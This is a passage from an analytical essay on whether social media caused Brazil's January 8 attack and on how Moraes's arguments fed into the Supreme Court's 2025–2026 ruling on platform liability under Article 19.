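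By his own test, blaming a company for the attack requires evidence of what it knew beforehand. The companies' rules against incitement show that they understood the general danger. A user's complaint about a specific call to storm Congress would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the company knew of the post and chose to leave it up. His point about knowledge after January 8 is a better reason to impose new duties on the companies than to hold them responsible for the attack.

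### Police, camps and the coup plot

Moraes also gave explanations for the attack besides social media. In the O Globo interview, he said fewer than a hundred riot police could have dispersed the crowd. He called it a serious mistake to have let people camp outside barracks for so long, and said that letting them onto the avenue leading to Congress was worse because officials did it deliberately.

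He also described what investigators had learned from questioning suspects. Speakers in the camps told people to go to Brasília. Financiers wanted them to invade Congress and stay until the government sent in the army, which the invaders would then try to win over. This is more direct evidence of how people came to take part than anything he said about algorithms, and much of it concerns speeches that people heard in person. The camps and the online campaign were not fully separate, since a camper could hear a speech and then pass on the invitation over WhatsApp.

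The failure of the police and the influence of social media may both have been necessary. Online calls could have made the crowd larger, while the lack of police let it enter the buildings. The poor turnout at the refineries marked on the "Beach Trip" map suggests that an online invitation alone was not enough. Moraes's January 2024 claim that the attack would hardly have been so massive without the networks fits these facts. To call online lies and mobilisation the "primary cause", he would have to show that they mattered more than the camps, the money and the open road to Congress, which he did not try to do.

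In Lisbon he said all of this had an underlying economic cause. Growth had stalled and wealth had become more concentrated, he said, and middle-class people blamed poorer groups who had recently gained access to education, health care and leisure. Extremists then used social networks to exploit that resentment.

Researchers have not settled how much the networks contributed. Ozawa and colleagues' comparison of Twitter and WhatsApp did not test whether messages on either service made anyone travel. A better study would compare towns where many people saw the calls with similar towns where few did, and check whether more people went to Brasília from the first group. The intelligence agency's bus records could supply part of the data, but researchers would also need to know who saw which posts, and the camps would complicate any comparison.

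Moraes set out the causes of the attack in detail at Bolsonaro's trial, where he spent five hours in September 2025 explaining why he would convict the former president and seven others. Correio Braziliense's *Bolsonaro está a um voto da condenação* (2025) printed his list of 13 acts in the plot, including a cabinet meeting, the misuse of the highway police during the election, a draft coup decree and a plan to assassinate officials. January 8 was the twelfth act, and he called it the "conclusion" of a plan under way since 2021.

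Social media appears in Moraes's list of 13 acts mainly as a place where the plotters spoke, and none of the acts is something a platform did or failed to do. He cited live broadcasts from July and August 2021 and November 2022. *Moraes defende condenação de Jair Bolsonaro* (Lavocat, 2025) reports that he treated the July 2021 broadcast, in which Bolsonaro questioned the voting machines, as the start of the coup narrative. In March, when he voted to accept the charges, he had also described a "hate cabinet" that fed disinformation to "digital militias", according to Itabira Online.

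The court was trying Bolsonaro and his allies, not any company, so that omission is not an admission that the platforms were blameless. The court convicted Bolsonaro of offences that included leading an armed criminal organisation and attempting a coup. But the vote treats the networks as tools of an organised group that planned to keep power and also used the police, the armed forces and government agencies. If that is right, the group is more likely than the networks to have been the primary cause.

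Justice Luiz Fux, the only dissenter, voted to acquit Bolsonaro and attributed January 8 to a "disorderly mob", according to IntelliNews' *Brazil's Supreme Court convicts Bolsonaro of coup plot*. His reading would leave more room for social media as a cause, because a crowd without central direction must have gathered some other way. Moraes answered him with a video of Bolsonaro speaking at a rally and asked whether anyone would call it free expression if a small-town mayor inflamed people against the local judge.

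### The charge of paternalism

In its August 2026 editorial, Gazeta do Povo accepts that many influencers are ignorant and that algorithms show people more of what they already like, but argues that Moraes turned these facts into a straw man to justify controlling the internet. It says people distrust the press for many reasons, including some news organisations' failure to criticise the Supreme Court. It also calls his view paternalistic, arguing that he treats citizens as unable to judge what they read.

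Moraes's critics also doubt that he can distinguish attacks on democracy from criticism of judges. Ramalho (2026) reports in *STF investigou influenciadores por críticas à Corte no inquérito das fake news* that files from the fake news inquiry show that the court investigated influencers and politicians for criticising its decisions and calling for the impeachment of justices. Wanting the Senate to remove a justice by constitutional means is very different from wanting a crowd to break into the court.

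Moraes said in Lisbon that nobody wanted to decide what counts as true news. He favoured minimal rules that would require transparent ranking criteria and ban objectively defined categories of content, using existing legal definitions for anti-democratic acts. In 2024 he told new law students that it was too easy to say that regulating social networks means opposing free speech, according to Faculdade de Direito da USP's *Temos de ficar alertas e fortalecer a democracia* (2024).

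Such rules would be narrower than his critics fear, if courts applied them as he described. But according to the editorial, in October 2022 Moraes and two colleagues on the electoral court backed the idea of "informational disorder", which let the court restrict material even when it accepted that the facts were true. That is hard to reconcile with his promise in Lisbon. He also doesn't answer the charge of paternalism by talking of brainwashing, since he assumes that people believed the false claims because they were manipulated, when many may have chosen channels that matched what they already thought.

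## From the attack to new liability rules for platforms

On March 28, 2023, the Supreme Court held a public hearing on whether Article 19 was constitutional. Justices Dias Toffoli and Luiz Fux had called it to inform two appeals. In one, somebody had used a fake Facebook profile to insult people. In the other, members of a group on Orkut, an early social network owned by Google, had called a teacher ugly and unbearable. Neither case involved the January 8 attack, but Moraes brought it into the discussion.

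He told the hearing that the platforms could not escape all responsibility just because they carried other people's messages. According to Pontes, he said that attackers had coordinated through social networks and that the attack resulted from the failure of a bankrupt model. Justice Gilmar Mendes was more cautious, saying that events like January 8 were "in some way" directly connected with abuse of the internet.

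The companies defended self-regulation. Meta's lawyer, Rodrigo Ruf Martins, denied that more liability would make the internet safer, and that Meta had failed to act during the 2022 election or on January 8. He argued that the company had its own reasons to remove harmful posts, because advertisers would not put their brands beside them. Google's lawyer, Guilherme Cardoso Sanches, said YouTube had removed more than a million videos in Brazil in 2022 for breaking its rules. He said that making platforms as liable for users' posts as for their own would force them to monitor everything people wrote.

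The point about advertisers is a fair reply to Moraes's claim that hate is profitable, but it doesn't explain why explicit calls to storm Congress stayed up for days. Sanches's warning about monitoring was stronger, and the court later tried to address it by not making companies liable for every unlawful post they failed to find.

### The bill that stalled

Congress already had a bill to change the rules, PL 2630, known as the fake news bill, which the Senate had passed in 2020. Pontes reports that the January 8 attack gave it new momentum, and Justice Gilmar Mendes (2023) said at a seminar two weeks before the hearing that the attack had revived the debate. Orlando Silva, the bill's rapporteur in the lower house, used the hearing to urge Congress to decide quickly. His version would have made platforms liable for harm from paid posts and given them a duty of care over listed crimes, including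 crimes against democracy.

The companies campaigned against the bill. Google put a link on its Brazilian home page to a text arguing that the bill could make the internet worse. On May 2, 2023, Moraes ordered Google and other companies to take down such material and told the police to question their executives. A week later, Telegram sent its users a message saying that the bill would end free expression. Moraes ordered Telegram to delete the message and send another calling the first one unlawful disinformation, or face a 72-hour suspension. Telegram complied.

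These orders are harder to defend than the January account blocks. The companies were arguing against a bill, and Moraes, who publicly supported regulation, used a criminal inquiry to stop them. His concern about a company using a dominant search page to lobby was reasonable, but a label or a right of reply would have addressed it without removing the argument.

Silva asked to postpone the vote planned for May 2 because he did not have enough votes to pass the bill, and in 2024 the speaker of the lower house dropped the bill in favour of a new working group. In *Moraes*, a report for Correio Braziliense, Marinho (2025) blames pressure from the technology companies, but that is only part of the explanation. Bolsonaro's party called the bill censorship, many evangelical deputies feared for religious speech, and supporters could not agree on who would enforce it.

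### Moraes's vote

With the bill stalled, the court went ahead. When the trial opened in November 2024, Moraes said from the bench that January 8 had shown that self-regulation had failed. In January 2025, with the case undecided, he told an event at the court that the country had to stop the big technology companies from evading regulation and accountability, as Costa reported. He voted against the companies on June 12.

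During his vote, Moraes played a video of the destruction in the three buildings. According to Marinho, Moraes said the networks had seen such images multiply and let them keep spreading throughout January 8. He added that more than 300 of the people convicted had incriminated themselves by filming the damage and immediately posting it, calling on others to join them.

This is better evidence against the platforms than most of what Moraes had offered before, because it concerns how they handled plainly unlawful posts over a known few hours. It does little to explain why people had travelled to Brasília. The videos also helped to convict the people who made them, so a platform that deletes such a post quickly needs to keep a copy for the police. Moraes had ordered platforms to keep copies of posts from the accounts he blocked in 2023, but the court did not make this a general duty.

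In the rest of his vote, he said the companies use algorithms without transparency, and that they may have a political ideology or a religion but cannot then pose as neutral. He repeated his argument from Lisbon that they could filter out Nazi and racist posts if they chose to, and added that they police copyright because failing to do so costs them money. He concluded that a company that positions, boosts and monetises content must answer for it.

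His vote did not decide the case, since a majority for changing the rule had formed the day before.

### What the majority adopted

On June 26, 2025, the court held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The justices agreed on the wording, according to the court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*.

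Much of the design came from other justices. CELE's *Informe de jurisprudencia* records that Toffoli proposed replacing Article 19 by extending the notice rule for intimate images in Article 21 of the same law. Luís Roberto Barroso, then the court's president, had argued that a notice should be enough for crimes other than those against a person's honour. In March 2023, Gilmar Mendes had described British proposals to judge platforms by their routine precautions instead of by each post.

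Moraes got less than he had argued for. The majority did not make a company liable just because its algorithm recommended an unlawful post or because it earned money from ads shown beside one. But it put anti-democratic acts first on its list of grave content, and it required each platform to have a representative in Brazil who can tell the authorities how the platform moderates posts, profiles users and sells advertising. That requirement covers part of the transparency Moraes wanted.

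The ruling replaces the single rule of Article 19 with several:

1. For most crimes and unlawful acts, a notice is enough. If a user or anyone else reports a post and the platform leaves it up, the platform can be liable for the harm. The same applies to accounts reported as fake.
2. For attacks on a person's honour, such as defamation, the platform is liable only if it disobeys a court order. Once a court has found a post offensive, however, a notice is enough to require the removal of identical copies.
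3. For paid advertisements, paid boosts and artificial distribution by bots, the court presumes the platform responsible even without a notice. The platform can escape by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
4. For a closed list of grave crimes, the platform must act without waiting for a notice. The list covers crimes against democracy, terrorism, encouraging suicide or self-harm, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women, serious crimes against children and vulnerable people, and human trafficking.

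A platform breaks the fourth rule only if there is a "systemic failure", meaning that it did not take adequate measures to prevent or remove the listed content. Measures are adequate if they provide the highest level of safety that the state of the art allows for that type of service. The standard therefore rises as the technology improves, and companies cannot be certain in advance that they meet it. An isolated post does not prove a systemic failure, but the notice rule still applies to it.

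The court left email, closed video meetings and private messages under Article 19. This matters for January 8 because the best-documented bus invitations spread on WhatsApp and Telegram. The exemption covers only communications between individuals that the constitution keeps secret, so it probably includes a family's WhatsApp group, however often its members forward a message, but not a public Telegram channel with 18,000 members.

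### The crimes on the list

The court defined anti-democratic acts by citing six provisions of the Penal Code. Three match charges that prosecutors brought after January 8: attempting a coup, using violence to abolish the democratic order, and inciting the armed forces against the constitutional powers. The other three (disrupting an election, political violence and sabotage) were not among the usual charges.

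Prosecutors also charged people with criminal association, damaging public property and damaging protected heritage, none of which is on the list. Ordinary incitement to crime is not on it either, because the court took only the part about the armed forces from the article on incitement. Platforms may therefore not have to look on their own initiative for a post urging people to smash a ministry's windows if it comes from someone who does not want to overthrow the government.

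Congress wrote the crimes against democracy into the Penal Code in 2021, before the attack and, as Gilmar Mendes pointed out, before any attempt to regulate platforms. That gives the list a firmer basis than a new definition of extremism or disinformation would have had, but companies must still judge whether a particular post fits.

### One post under both rules

Suppose that on a Friday a man posts a public video on Facebook telling people to enter the state assembly on Sunday and stay until the army removes the governor. A crowd breaks in, and a guard who is hurt sues Facebook. Under the old rule she would generally lose unless Facebook had disobeyed a court order to remove that video. Under the ruling, the result depends on how the video spread and what Facebook did:

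| Circumstances | Facebook's position |
|---|---|
| Someone reported the video on Friday and Facebook left it up | It can be liable |
| Nobody reported it, and it was an isolated post | It is not liable |
| Nobody reported it, but many similar videos were circulating and Facebook had no adequate system for catching them | It can be liable for systemic failure |
| The man paid Facebook to show the video to more people | The court presumes it responsible, but it can prove that it acted diligently |
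| The man sent the video privately to friends on WhatsApp instead | Its owner, Meta, is liable only if it disobeys a court order |

The guard must still show that the video caused her injury. That will be difficult if most of the crowd came from a camp outside a barracks and never saw the video. The court did not settle how much social media contributed to January 8, and a judge in a case like this would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

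### Whether judges wrote the law

André Mendonça was the first justice to vote to keep Article 19 unchanged, and Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques later dissented too. Mendonça compared social networks to the press and concluded that the state could not restrict their freedom to inform. Moraes had made the same comparison in 2023 to argue that platforms should answer for their content as newspapers do. The comparison does little to resolve the disagreement, because the press is both free to inform and liable for what it publishes, and because editors read articles before printing them, which Facebook does not normally do with posts.

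Critics also objected that the court was doing the work of Congress. Barroso answered that "the court is not legislating", as quoted in Voces del Sur's *Brazil’s Supreme Court decides platforms must be held accountable for user content* (2025). He argued that judges must have clear criteria for the cases that reach them, and the ruling applies only until Congress passes a new law.

The court had to decide the two appeals, but it could have done so with a much narrower ruling, as neither a fake profile nor a group insulting a teacher required a list of crimes that includes terrorism and coups. Cruz (2025), in *O Supremo legislador*, examined the court's method in this case, which is to keep a statute in force but read it in a way that fits the constitution. Courts ordinarily use this technique, but here the court stretched it a long way. Massaro and Reis (2025), in *From Shield to Scrutiny*,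 note that the 2014 law already made an exception for intimate images, and the court turned that exception into the general rule. The list of grave crimes also closely resembles the one in the bill that deputies had failed to pass. The ruling is hard to defend as interpretation, and the court's best defence is that Congress had years to act and can still replace the ruling.

### Whether platforms will remove too much

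Mendonça also argued that deleting whole profiles was prior censorship, except where accounts were fake or criminal. Moraes replied during his vote that the case was about responsibility for the criminal abuse of speech and did not limit anyone's freedom to speak. But this leaves out how companies are likely to behave, since a company has good reason to delete a doubtful post if leaving it up may cost it damages and deleting it costs nothing.

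The ruling encourages this for the listed crimes. A user can go to court to restore a post the platform removed, but must show that it was lawful and gets no compensation from the platform even after winning. ARTIGO 19 (2025), a free-expression group unrelated to the clause of the same name, raised related concerns about the limits of algorithmic moderation and the uncertain duty of care.

The majority included safeguards. It kept the court-order rule for attacks on honour so that companies would not delete uncomfortable criticism, ruled out liability without fault, and required platforms to give users reasons and a way to appeal. It called these procedures "self-regulation", so the court kept a system that Moraes had declared a failure but made it compulsory and set minimum requirements for it. How well the safeguards work will depend on whether users appeal, and most people whose posts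 are removed probably will not go to court.

### Appeals and enforcement in 2026

The ruling drew thirteen requests for clarification. Coutinho (2026) reported in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras* that the court unanimously approved a revised text on June 17, 2026, and declared it final at once. The revised text made a platform that ignores a notice jointly liable with the author of the post, so a victim can claim the full amount from the company. But it also gave companies a defence if they had examined the post carefully and had reasonable doubt that it was unlawful.

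Although the justices agreed overall, Toffoli recorded in *Proposta consolidada* that Mendonça and Nunes Marques opposed joint liability and that Flávio Dino, who had moved from the justice ministry to the court, opposed the new defence. The court also changed the presumption for paid posts and bots to one of fault, which the company can rebut, and allowed users to ask a judge to stop a removal before it happens.

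*Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that the court did not say what a valid notice must contain, set deadlines for removal, or limit the duty of care to manifestly unlawful posts. The last omission matters most for political speech, where a company may have to judge whether angry words about the army amount to a crime.

The new rules apply from August 5, 2025, and to older posts still online after that date. They therefore offer almost no way to obtain damages from the platforms for January 8. Companies had until mid-August 2026, 60 days from June 18, to put the duty of care into practice. In July, TRF6, a federal appeals court, circulated the text to its judges in *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026).

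The government had meanwhile begun its own enforcement. President Lula signed Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026) and a second decree on online violence against women. They took effect on July 20, according to TozziniFreire's *Brasil* (2026). They made the data protection agency, the ANPD, responsible for supervising platforms and enforcing their duties, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil new rules for internet application providers* (2026). Chambers' *New decrees update the Brazilian Internet Bill of Rights* lists online fraud among the serious crimes that platforms must work to prevent. Fraud is not on the court's closed list, so the government appears to have used a decree to widen a duty that Congress never voted on. In its June text, the court accepted that the executive may regulate the matter within constitutional limits.

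In August 2025 Congress passed a law to protect children online, but in June 2026 the court was still asking it for a general law on platform liability.

It is too early to know whether the rules would stop another call to storm Congress from staying online for five days. Platforms must publish annual reports on the notices they receive and on advertising and boosts, but the court did not require figures for posts they remove unprompted. Those figures, with the number of views each post had before removal, would be most useful for testing the duty that Moraes's argument about January 8 helped to justify. The ruling also leaves electoral law and the electoral court's rules in place, so researchers studying the October 2026 campaign would have to separate the ruling's effect from the effect of those rules and laws.

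The litigation has not ended, although the court declared its June decision final. The court will hear four more appeals on platform liability on December 16, 2026, with Google and Facebook among the appellants, according to *Brazil Supreme Court Sets Dec 16 Tech Case* (Mann, 2026).
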